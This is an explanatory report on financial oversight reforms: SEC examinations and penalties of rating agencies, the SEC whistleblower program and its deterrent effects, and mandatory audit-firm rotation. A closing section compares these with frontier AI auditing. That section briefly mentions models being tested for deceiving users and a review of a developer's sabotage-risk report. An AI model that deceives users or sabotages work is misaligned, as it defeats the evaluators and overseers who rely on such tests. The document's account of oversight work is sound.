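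The SEC's first annual examinations, published in 2011, found that some agencies had apparently failed to follow their own methods or to make timely and accurate disclosures (Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*). In 2013, six of the ten registered agencies had not followed their own methods, and nine had not kept adequate records of their rating decisions, according to Carrier Management (2013). The 2018 report noted better procedures but again found agencies departing from their own criteria (ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018)).

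These findings can't show whether ratings have improved, because examiners don't judge the rating methods themselves. An agency could follow a poor method perfectly, or depart from a good one for a sensible reason. The public reports also don't name the agencies at fault, so investors can't use the reports to choose between agencies. Nor can researchers check whether the agencies with the worst findings had the least accurate ratings.

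### Penalties

The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*, which lists enforcement orders against rating agencies from 2010 to 2024, includes a January 2015 case in which S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million and stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. The SEC found that in 2011, a year after Dodd-Frank, S&P had rated these securities using looser assumptions than the ones it had told investors about. The reputation hypothesis predicts the opposite. The threat of penalties may have made agencies cautious about corporate bonds without stopping them from competing for structured deals.

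In 2018 Moody's agreed to pay $16.25 million, mostly for poor internal controls over the models it used to rate securities backed by home loans. It had corrected more than 650 ratings, partly because of errors in those models. In this case, the new rules on controls addressed a problem that clearly affected accuracy.

Other penalties had less to do with the quality of ratings. In September 2024 six agencies agreed to pay about $49 million in total for not keeping employees' work-related text messages. Moody's and S&P paid $20 million each, which was about 0.3% of Moody's revenue that year. The largest payments settled claims under older laws. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states over pre-crisis mortgage ratings.

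The SEC has also limited what an agency may rate. In 2013 Egan-Jones, a small agency, became the first to lose its registration for some classes of securities, after the SEC accused it of lying on an application (*Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*). It could no longer rate asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency, though it could still rate companies. Egan-Jones and KBRA now issue most of the private ratings that insurers use.

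Egan-Jones applied in October 2025 to regain its registration in both classes. In March 2026, the SEC questioned whether the agency had the money and management to produce sound ratings consistently, citing findings from its annual examinations (*Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026)). The same day, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that bars an agency from rating a client that provides at least 10% of its revenue. One client had requested an unusually large number of ratings (Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026)). The SEC denied the registration application on August 12. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to resolve the SEC's concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected.

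This case shows that examination findings can have serious consequences for an agency, but no study appears to have isolated their effect on rating accuracy. The PCAOB staggered its inspections, but the SEC began examining all the registered agencies at about the same time, and there were only ten to compare.

GAO's *Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations* (2026) found that the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which examines the rating agencies, did not evaluate in fiscal year 2024 whether its staff procedures were effective. The SEC division that examines other financial firms did evaluate its procedures that year.

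## Paying employees to report fraud: the SEC whistleblower program

Auditors and rating agencies mostly see what a company shows them, but some employees may know about a fraud from the day it starts. Under section 922 of Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays people who report such frauds a share of the penalties it collects.

### Who finds fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find whoever first set the exposure in motion, who was often not the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the media labeled the whistleblower. An early version by Dyck and colleagues gives these shares:

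| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Stock analysts | About 14% |
| Regulators other than the SEC | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Short sellers, who bet on falling share prices, account for much of the rest. The count probably understates the role of employees, since a journalist's secret source may have worked at the company. It also understates what audits achieve, because it leaves out frauds that auditors stop before publication.

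Employees rarely have to search for a fraud, but exposing one can end their careers. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties.

Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, and the False Claims Act entitles people who expose fraud against the government to 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million. The gap between industries remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Still, some health care fraud may be easier for staff to recognize, such as a bill for treatment that no patient received.

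### Protection in 2002, rewards in 2010

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley made it illegal for public companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this led more employees to expose fraud, though their data end only two years later. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that in the law's early years employees won just 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department decided at the first stage.

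Even perfect protection from retaliation gives an employee nothing to gain by reporting fraud. Suppose reporting would cost a manager $500,000 in future pay. A law that fully prevents retaliation reduces that loss to zero. A possible award of $5 million makes reporting worthwhile, even without protection, if the chance of winning it is above 10%.

Dodd-Frank added rewards and a second, stronger protection against retaliation:

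| | Sarbanes-Oxley 806 | Dodd-Frank 922 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an employee must tell to be protected | A supervisor, Congress or a federal agency | The SEC |
| Where to complain first | Labor Department, within 180 days | Federal court, usually within six years |
| Compensation for lost wages | Back pay | Double back pay |
| Reward | None | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

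The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC when the company fired him. The SEC's rules extended Dodd-Frank's protection to people like him, but the Court rejected that reading because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

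Employees who report fraud only to their employer can still seek back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley, but Dodd-Frank allows twice as much for those who report to the SEC. A manager who earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for two years after being fired for reporting fraud could seek $400,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley or $800,000 under Dodd-Frank. Digital Realty won its case, but the ruling gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before they talk to their boss.

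### From a tip to a payment

A successful tip goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone sends the SEC information, through a lawyer if they want to stay anonymous. They must do so before investigators ask them about the subject, and the information must come from their own knowledge or analysis.
2. SEC staff open an investigation or pass the tip to a team already working on the case.
3. If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
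4. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest.
5. The SEC's commissioners decide whether the tip contributed to the case and set the percentage. Important information and extensive help raise it. Unreasonable delay, involvement in the fraud or interference with the company's own reporting system lowers it.
6. The SEC pays from a fund that it finances with violators' penalties.

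One award went to a former surgeon in Brazil who reported a kickback scheme at the local unit of the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet. According to Chicago Booth, the company's penalty was $30 million in 2017, so the award had to be between $3 million and $9 million. The whistleblower received $4.5 million, or 15%.

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive 30% of the money collected if that would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing that would reduce the award. The presumption therefore covers cases in which the SEC expects to collect up to about $16.7 million. It would not have applied to Zimmer Biomet, where 30% was $9 million.

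In larger cases the SEC may still pay close to the maximum. In June 2026 it awarded nearly $20 million to a whistleblower who revealed a securities manipulation scheme and met with its staff many times to explain complex transactions. WFTV's *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026) reports that the whistleblower's lawyers put the sanctions above $75 million, which would make the award at most about 27% of the total.

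An award can also be worth nothing. The same month, the SEC granted the full 30% to a company's chief compliance officer but had not yet collected any money, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026). Compliance officers normally can't receive awards because finding misconduct is their job. The SEC made an exception because this one reasonably believed that investors would otherwise suffer substantial losses.

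### Evidence that the program deterred fraud

Awards show that the SEC used some tips, but the program may do more good by discouraging fraud. That effect is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank covered all public companies at almost the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to find a comparison group.

By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts covering financial fraud as well as Medicaid fraud. If one of their pension funds owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, an employee could argue that the company had defrauded the state and claim a reward. Companies held by these funds therefore already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers, while other companies first faced it in 2011. Berger and Lee compared the two groups using difference-in-differences and data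 on more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014.

Most fraud stays hidden, so they measured its likelihood with the F-score, which Dechow, Ge and colleagues built in 2011 from the accounts of companies that the SEC had accused of misstatements. In its simplest version, the score works like this:

x = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × growth in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × (1 if the company issued shares or debt, 0 if not)

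F-score = [e^x / (1 + e^x)] / 0.0037

Accruals, receivables, inventory and soft assets are measured as fractions of total assets. Soft assets are all assets except cash, property and equipment, and managers have more freedom in valuing them. The second line divides the estimated probability of a misstatement by the average probability, 0.0037, so a company with a score of 2 has twice the average risk.

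After the SEC's program began, the estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies relative to the others, depending on the model. For a company with average risk, the likelihood would fall from 0.37% a year to between 0.29% and 0.33%. These annual rates are low because they count only misstatements that the SEC discovers and acts on.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They may not have, because pension funds don't choose shares at random and the starting years include the financial crisis, from which different kinds of companies may have recovered at different speeds. This is especially a concern for the F-score because ordinary business decisions affect it. A company that stops issuing shares and debt lowers its score by about 64% if nothing else changes.

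The study's estimate also depends on managers having taken the state laws seriously, even though the argument that accounting fraud cheats a state through its pension fund was fairly untested. Berger and Lee have some evidence that they did. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 11.5% after companies became exposed to a state law, and it fell more where whistleblowers stood to earn more. If Dodd-Frank also added to the pressure on companies already exposed, the study understates Dodd-Frank's effect.

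Berger and Lee also suggest that the program prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large public companies. They multiply 17%, the midpoint of their range, by a separate estimate that 11.2% of such companies commit fraud. The 1.9% figure is much less convincing than their main result, because the 17% comes from companies that the relevant pension funds did not own, and pension funds are most likely to own large companies.

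Wiedman and Zhu report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* that abnormal accruals at US companies fell by about 11% after the program began. They fell significantly more than at Canadian companies, and they did not fall significantly at US health care companies, whose employees could already earn rewards under the federal False Claims Act. Accruals are weak evidence, but these results are consistent with Berger and Lee's and don't rely on pension funds.

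Wiedman and Zhu also found that companies reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. They read this as an improvement, but DeFond and Lennox's work on inspections suggests that auditors in those years may have been missing weaknesses.

Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, examines insiders' trades rather than accounting measures. After the program began, insiders at companies where it did more to make whistleblowing likely earned less from buying their own company's shares and made fewer sales ahead of bad news. The three studies make it likely that the program deterred some misconduct, but the size of its effect on accounting fraud is uncertain.

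Berger and Lee found no effect on audit fees. They did not measure other costs, such as what companies spend on investigating false accusations.

### Do employees bypass their own companies?

Companies that lobbied against the program argued that employees would go straight to the SEC and undermine the internal reporting systems that Sarbanes-Oxley had required companies to build. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2017) found that the lobbying companies had significantly weaker internal systems than companies that did not lobby. Share prices also rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks around the events that led to the program, which suggests that investors expected it to help. The lobbying companies could still have been right that the program would undermine good reporting systems, even if their own were weak.

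Wiedman and Zhu provide better evidence. They found that accruals fell more at companies with poor internal reporting programs, and that after 2011 companies disclosed fewer problems with ethics hotlines and similar systems. Companies that fear a tip to the SEC have a reason to make employees comfortable reporting internally.

The SEC can also increase an award if the whistleblower reported internally. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day the company was told. The Zimmer Biomet whistleblower tipped off the company first. In several earlier annual reports, the SEC said that around 80% of the current and former employees who won awards had first raised their concerns internally. That figure leaves out everyone whose tip didn't lead to an award, so it doesn't measure how many people skip the internal system.

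### Do rewards attract bad tips?

The SEC's tip totals overstate how many people send tips. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, according to Orrick (2026). About 27,000 were whistleblower tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of those.

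Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 whistleblower tips in 2024. Excluding their tips, the number rose from about 11,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 the following year, an increase of more than a third, while the official total rose by only 8%. The fall in payouts that year did not visibly discourage people from reporting, though many may not have known about it.

Whistleblowers classified only 11% of their 2025 tips as being about corporate disclosures and accounts. Market manipulation and fraudulent offerings each made up more than a quarter. Most of the program's work therefore concerns matters that auditors don't cover.

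The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025. The penalty doesn't stop bad tips from people who never claim an award.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used lawsuits under the federal False Claims Act to test whether money lowers the quality of tips. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the additional whistleblowers had mostly been opportunists, those shares should have fallen. The result may not carry over fully to the SEC, because filing a lawsuit takes much more effort than sending a tip.

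### Does it pay to wait?

Awards are a percentage of the sanctions, so a whistleblower could gain by letting a fraud grow. If a fraud would bring $10 million in sanctions today and $15 million next year, waiting raises a 20% award from $2 million to $3 million. If the SEC cuts the percentage to 15% because of the delay, the later award is $2.25 million. Waiting then raises the expected award only if the chance that someone else reports first, or that the case fails, is below about 11%.

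The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025. In July 2026 it awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months to report, including about a year after hiring a lawyer and learning about the program. Some people therefore delay even when they know about the rewards, but the rewards may not be the cause. Fear of losing a job is also a good reason to wait, and some of these people might never have come forward without the program.

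### Awards and denials since 2024

Award totals vary greatly from year to year:

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The figures for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. A few large cases explain much of the variation. Two people split an award of about $98 million that made up more than a third of the 2024 total, according to Phillips & Cohen. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who helped expose a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). Whistleblower Network News calculated that by August, three people had received nearly 90%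 of the year's awards so far.

Denials rose from 58% of the SEC's final orders on award claims in 2022 to 67% in 2024 and 83% in 2025 up to early September, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). In fiscal 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, though a government shutdown took up about half of that period.

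Part of the increase may come from the SEC clearing out weak claims faster, but the agency has also become stricter. In May 2025 it refused an award to people who had taken their information to the press before sending it to the SEC, and it declined to waive the rule, though it had sometimes done so before. Outsiders can't judge most of these decisions because the SEC conceals the names of the whistleblower and the company. This protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it also keeps researchers from checking which tips exposed which frauds.

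Awards may shrink in the next few years regardless of the denial rate, because the SEC is imposing smaller sanctions. It obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, including $235 million that a court deemed already satisfied in another case (SEC, 2026). Excluding that amount, the total was about $860 million, compared with roughly $2.7 billion in 2025 after similar exclusions.

Other federal agencies are expanding their rewards. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, proposed copying the SEC's 30% presumption in June 2026 (Cohen Milstein, *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations*, 2026) and has since approved the change. Between July and September, the CFTC awarded more than $150 million to ten people, almost as much as the SEC awarded all year, according to Newsroom America. In October, the Justice Department (2026)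 announced a program that pays an up-front award when a tip leads to criminal charges, whereas SEC whistleblowers have to wait until the case is over and the money has been collected.

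## The push to rotate audit firms: dropped in the United States, adopted in Europe

A new audit firm might find problems that the previous one missed. Sarbanes-Oxley requires individual audit partners to rotate, but a company can keep the same firm indefinitely. In 2002 Congress considered limiting how long a firm could audit the same company, heard conflicting testimony and asked GAO to study the idea. The PCAOB considered mandatory firm rotation in 2011 and later dropped it, while the European Union made it law in 2014.

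### The case for a time limit

Fortune 1000 companies had kept the same audit firm for an average of 22 years, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), even though many had just replaced Andersen. About a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50 years. An auditor that expects to stay that long has a lot to lose by objecting to a client's accounts.

Suppose an audit earns the firm $1 million of profit a year. Large companies historically changed auditors at a rate of about 3% a year, so the firm has a 97% chance of keeping the client each year. If it discounts future profit at 8% a year, the value of keeping the client is:

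no limit: $1 million × 0.97 / (1.08 − 0.97) ≈ $8.8 million

limit with n years left: $8.8 million × [1 − (0.97 / 1.08)ⁿ]

Under a ten-year limit, the firm would have about $5.5 million at stake after its first year, $2.4 million after its seventh and nothing after its tenth. In practice it would still have something to lose, because it could sell consulting to the same client once its term as auditor ended.

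Supporters also argue that an auditor will be more careful if it knows a competitor will soon see its work. The PCAOB later quoted the argument that Andersen would have treated Enron very differently in 1996 if it had known that Peat Marwick, now part of KPMG, would take over the audit in 1997.

### The case against

Replacing a whole firm loses more knowledge of the company than replacing one partner. GAO surveyed audit firms with at least ten public clients, along with finance chiefs and audit committee chairs at Fortune 1000 companies. About 79% of the firms and companies thought changing auditors raised the risk of a failed audit in the new auditor's first years. About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their best people to other clients as their term with a company neared its end, which they admitted would also raise the risk.

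Nearly all the audit firms expected the first year's work to cost them over 20% more than a later year's. Companies would also have to choose a new auditor and explain their business to it. GAO estimated the extra first-year cost at 43% to 128% of a normal audit fee. Audit fees at the large companies GAO checked were only about 0.04% of operating expenses, so a company with $10 billion of expenses would pay about $4 million for its audit and an extra $1.7 million to $5.1 million when it changed firms. Spread over ten years, the extra cost is at most about $510,000 a year.

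The shortage of large audit firms is a more serious problem. In 2003 the Big Four audited companies that made 99% of all sales by US public companies. If one of the four is a multinational's outgoing auditor and another sells it consulting services that its auditor may not provide, the multinational has two firms left to choose from, and perhaps only one of those knows its industry.

Nearly all the audit firms and companies in GAO's survey thought rotation would cost more than it was worth. They would have borne the costs, so their opposition is weak evidence on its own. But most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates GAO interviewed agreed.

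### How the idea failed in the United States

GAO concluded that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, and advised waiting several years to see what the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley achieved. It said PCAOB inspections could also provide a fresh look at an auditor's work. In January 2003 a commission of the Conference Board, a business research group, had suggested a voluntary version, in which audit committees would consider a new firm when, for instance, the current one had served for more than ten years or the company employed the audit firm's former partners.

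On August 16, 2011, the PCAOB issued a concept release, a document used to test an idea before any formal proposal, asking for comments on compulsory rotation. Its chairman, James Doty, called rotation a "counterweight" to the conflict that arises because clients pay their auditors (Doty (2011), in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*). One of the board's questions was whether a limit should apply only to relationships longer than ten years. The board also acknowledged that a preliminary look at inspection data showed no correlation between an auditor's tenure and the number of inspectors' findings.

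*PCAOB Standing Advisory Group Views Auditor Independence as Core to Auditing* (Hamilton, 2011) reported that the PCAOB's advisory group was divided over rotation. The PCAOB received more than 600 comment letters, most of them opposed, and held public hearings in 2012. On July 8, 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation. Supporters of the bill said rotation would be expensive and unworkable with so few large audit firms. Opponents said Congress was protecting cozy relationships between companies and their auditors.

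The Senate never passed the bill, but according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014), the PCAOB had taken rotation off its agenda by May 2014 after resistance from legislators.

### What the European Union adopted

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has applied since June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. A firm can audit such an entity for no more than ten years and must then wait four years before auditing it again. A country may let companies extend the ten years to 20 if they put the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if they hire two firms to audit them jointly. Countries may also set a shorter limit, such as Italy's nine years.

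The extensions weaken the rule considerably. In the earlier example, an auditor that expected to stay for 20 years would have about $7.7 million at stake after its first year, close to the $8.8 million it would have with no limit. The tender in year ten also gives the auditor a reason to please the managers who may influence the result. Germany abolished its extensions in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts. EY had audited Wirecard for about ten years, so a strict ten-year limit would probably have come too late to help.

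The regulation also restricts what auditors can sell to their audit clients. Its list of banned services overlaps with the American one but adds most tax work, payroll and the design of internal controls. Countries can allow some tax and valuation work if it has little or no effect on the accounts.

Services that remain legal are subject to a cap. Once a firm has sold them to an audit client for three years in a row, its fees for them in the next year can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If the audit fees were €1.0 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, the cap is:

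0.70 × (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 3 = €0.77 million

If Enron had paid the same audit fee for three years as it did in 2000, the cap would have limited Andersen's consulting fees to $17.5 million, compared with the $27 million it earned. Neither the cap nor the American rules limit a firm's consulting for companies it doesn't audit. Firms that audit public-interest entities still earn an average of 67% of their revenue from non-audit work, according to Albuquerque (2025), *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque at the IESBA Ethics and Independence*.

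### Why long relationships can look good

Most research on auditor tenure comes from places where companies change audit firms voluntarily. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) reviews dozens of these studies. Many found higher audit quality under longer-serving auditors. In one, fraudulent accounts were more likely when the auditor had served for three years or less. Others found that quality rose with tenure at first and then declined.

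These results don't show that a long relationship improves an audit, because companies that change auditors are often in trouble already. Take 1,000 invented companies, of which 800 are sound and have a 1% chance of misstating their accounts, and 200 are troubled and have a 10% chance. The auditor makes no difference to either figure, but troubled companies change auditors more often:

| | Sound companies | Troubled companies | Expected misstatements | Rate |
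|---|---|---|---|---|
| New auditor | 50 | 50 | 5.5 | 5.5% |
| Same auditor as before | 750 | 150 | 22.5 | 2.5% |

New auditors appear to have more than twice as many bad audits, but forcing all 1,000 companies to change auditors would leave their total at 28. Long relationships between auditors and companies can also look good because no new auditor has come in to find the old errors.

A compulsory change avoids much of this problem because its timing is fixed in advance. It also changes the auditor's incentives, because an auditor near its term limit cannot expect to be reappointed. Andersen's collapse forced many companies to change firms at once, but studies of those changes conflict. They are also weak evidence about routine rotation, because the new auditors had special reason to distrust Andersen's work. Spain adopted a rotation rule too, but repealed it before any company had to comply.

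### Italy

Italy passed a rotation rule in 1975 and has applied it to all listed companies since the mid-1980s. Under the original version, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so it had to choose another firm after nine years. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied 171 nonfinancial companies over 1,184 company-years from 1985 to 2004. There were too few Italian companies to estimate abnormal accruals by industry in the usual way, so they compared each company's working capital, excluding cash and short-term debt, with what its own past sales would predict:

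abnormal accruals = working capital − (last year's working capital / last year's sales) × this year's sales

If a company has €20 million of working capital on €100 million of sales, and its sales rise to €110 million, it should need €22 million. If it reports €25 million, the extra €3 million counts as abnormal. Managers may have overstated stock or unpaid customer bills.

The researchers then compared each company with itself at different points in the nine years. On average, abnormal accruals were lower by 1.2% of sales in the auditor's last three-year term than in its first. For a company with €100 million of sales, that is €1.2 million less reported profit. Share prices also responded more strongly to earnings in the last term.

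The paper attributes the result to auditors becoming stricter once they could no longer be reappointed. Another possible explanation is that they had come to know the company better. Learning should help most in the early years, but average accruals in the first and second terms did not differ significantly, which slightly favors the paper's explanation. Either way, the result rests mainly on accruals, which are a weak measure.

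Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found a similar pattern in Italy but drew the opposite lesson. Earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a rotation than later on, so they concluded that the evidence did not support compulsory rotation. The outgoing firm did not cut its effort in its final year, contrary to what American firms had told GAO they would do, but it charged 7% more than normal. The new firm charged 16% less in its first year while working 17% more hours, so its fee per hour was about 28% below normal:

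0.84 / 1.17 ≈ 0.72

Later fees more than made up for the discount. The extra hours are still fewer than one would expect from the American firms' forecasts of added cost.

Disciplinary records also suggest that the early years are riskier. Of the audit partners whom Italy's securities regulator suspended between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in the first three years of an engagement, compared with 39% of the observations in Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's sample, though the two groups are not identical.

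Neither study can show whether Italian audits would have been better without a limit, because every listed company had one. Since 2006, Italian companies have had to appoint their auditor for a single nine-year term. The earlier pattern should have faded after that change if hopes of reappointment caused it, but continued if learning did. However, Italy adopted international accounting standards at about the same time, so the two periods are hard to compare.

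The results may apply better to France or Germany than to the United States. On an index of auditors' risk of being sued, all three European countries score 6.22 and the United States scores 15.

### South Korea

South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms after six years, but only from 2006 to 2010. In *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) compared companies that had to change firms both with companies that had long-standing auditors before the rule and with companies that changed voluntarily. Abnormal accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison.

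Audit fees at companies forced to change audit firms were significantly higher than before the rule, but fees and hours also rose at companies that were not forced to change. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule affected the whole market. It could equally mean that something else made Korean audits more expensive in those years.

Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, also concluded that the policy had not worked as intended. Accruals were lower when rotation moved a company from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four, so the choice of new auditor may matter more than the rotation itself.

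An older Korean policy seems to have done better. Regulators could assign an auditor to a company they considered likely to manipulate its accounts, and a 2009 study by Kim and Yi found less manipulation afterward. South Korea extended that approach in a 2017 law, under which a listed company generally chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator then assigns one for three. This is closer to the Franken amendment's plan for rating agencies than to the European rule, under which the company still picks the next firm.

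### Europe since 2016

Mnif and Bouassida (2026) compared European listed companies before and after the EU reform and found that abnormal accruals fell, according to a summary of their paper in *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* by EUTRUST, an EU-funded project. The fall is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute to rotation because the rotation limit, service bans and fee cap all took effect together, and other things changed in those years too. In the same study, abnormal accruals were lower where the auditor had served longer. EUTRUST reads this as evidence against rotation, but it could also mean that healthier companies keep their auditors longer.

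The reform was also meant to loosen the Big Four's hold on the market, but it seems to have failed to do so. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the companies covered by the rule with three groups: privately held companies, American companies, and companies in Italy, which already had rotation. It found little or no reduction in concentration. Thomadakis (2025) reports in *A decade of EU audit reform* that the number of audit firms has fallen significantly.

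Rotation may still have made the large firms compete harder. A study for the European Parliament (2019) found more rivalry among them after the reform. Measures of concentration can miss this, because if Deloitte and KPMG each win a client of the same size from the other, their market shares stay the same.

Britain kept the ten-year limit when it left the EU, and companies there can still extend it to 20 years with a tender. The EU does not plan to change its limit either. In September 2025 Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner for financial services, said the 2014 reform had brought "real improvements" and that she saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules. She cited feedback from stakeholders, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with companies not subject to the rule.

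She did want to change how countries supervise auditors. Some national regulators can search offices and seize documents, while others can't, and some lack the staff to inspect enough audits. The EU committee that coordinates them has no legal authority or budget of its own. The American research on inspections supports this plan better than the Italian and Korean studies support rotation.

The European Commission consulted on audit supervision in spring 2026. Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, had said a legislative proposal could follow in the second half of the year. The group supports targeted changes but warns that moving more power to the EU level could duplicate national oversight and add unnecessary costs (*EU audit supervision reform* (2025)).

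## AI audit laws and evaluation practice compared with the financial reforms

In December 2026 six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They already test their own models and sometimes invite outsiders to test them. The new arrangements apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They resemble what Congress required of public companies in 2002: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

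### Who tests frontier models

AI developers do most of the testing themselves. Before releasing a model, their staff test what it can do, such as find software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon, and how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users. They publish the results in a document called a system card. Some developers also give early access to outside groups, such as the nonprofit METR, and to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

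Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed this outside testing as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, so they could send a model questions and read its answers but could not look inside it. They worked under confidential contracts that differed from case to case. Developers had a lot of influence over the timing and scope of the tests and over what came out, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. The terms of some better-known cases were roughly these:

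| Case | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Access | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | METR took no fee | The model and its written reasoning before release, plus answers to METR's questions | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (2025) | Anthropic | METR took no fee | The unredacted report | METR |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models (2025) | Each chose the other | Each paid for its own work | The models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each published its own findings |
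| UK and US government tests before release | Developers agreed to them voluntarily | Taxpayers | In some cases, the model's reasoning and internal documents | The institutes published some results, and developers summarized others |

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credits from them. It therefore has no audit fee to lose, whereas Andersen risked losing its fee from Enron. But METR needs access to do its work, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite it next time.

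Brundage and colleagues report that, under these arrangements, the British and American institutes found safety issues that developers fixed before release. These fixes resemble the audit adjustments in the Chinese rotation study, which showed errors that auditors had caught before publication.

The US government's role grew in 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which the law firm King & Spalding takes as a sign that at least part of the evaluation will stay out of public view. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework for these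 reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation). There are good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret, but secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are.

### The September accord

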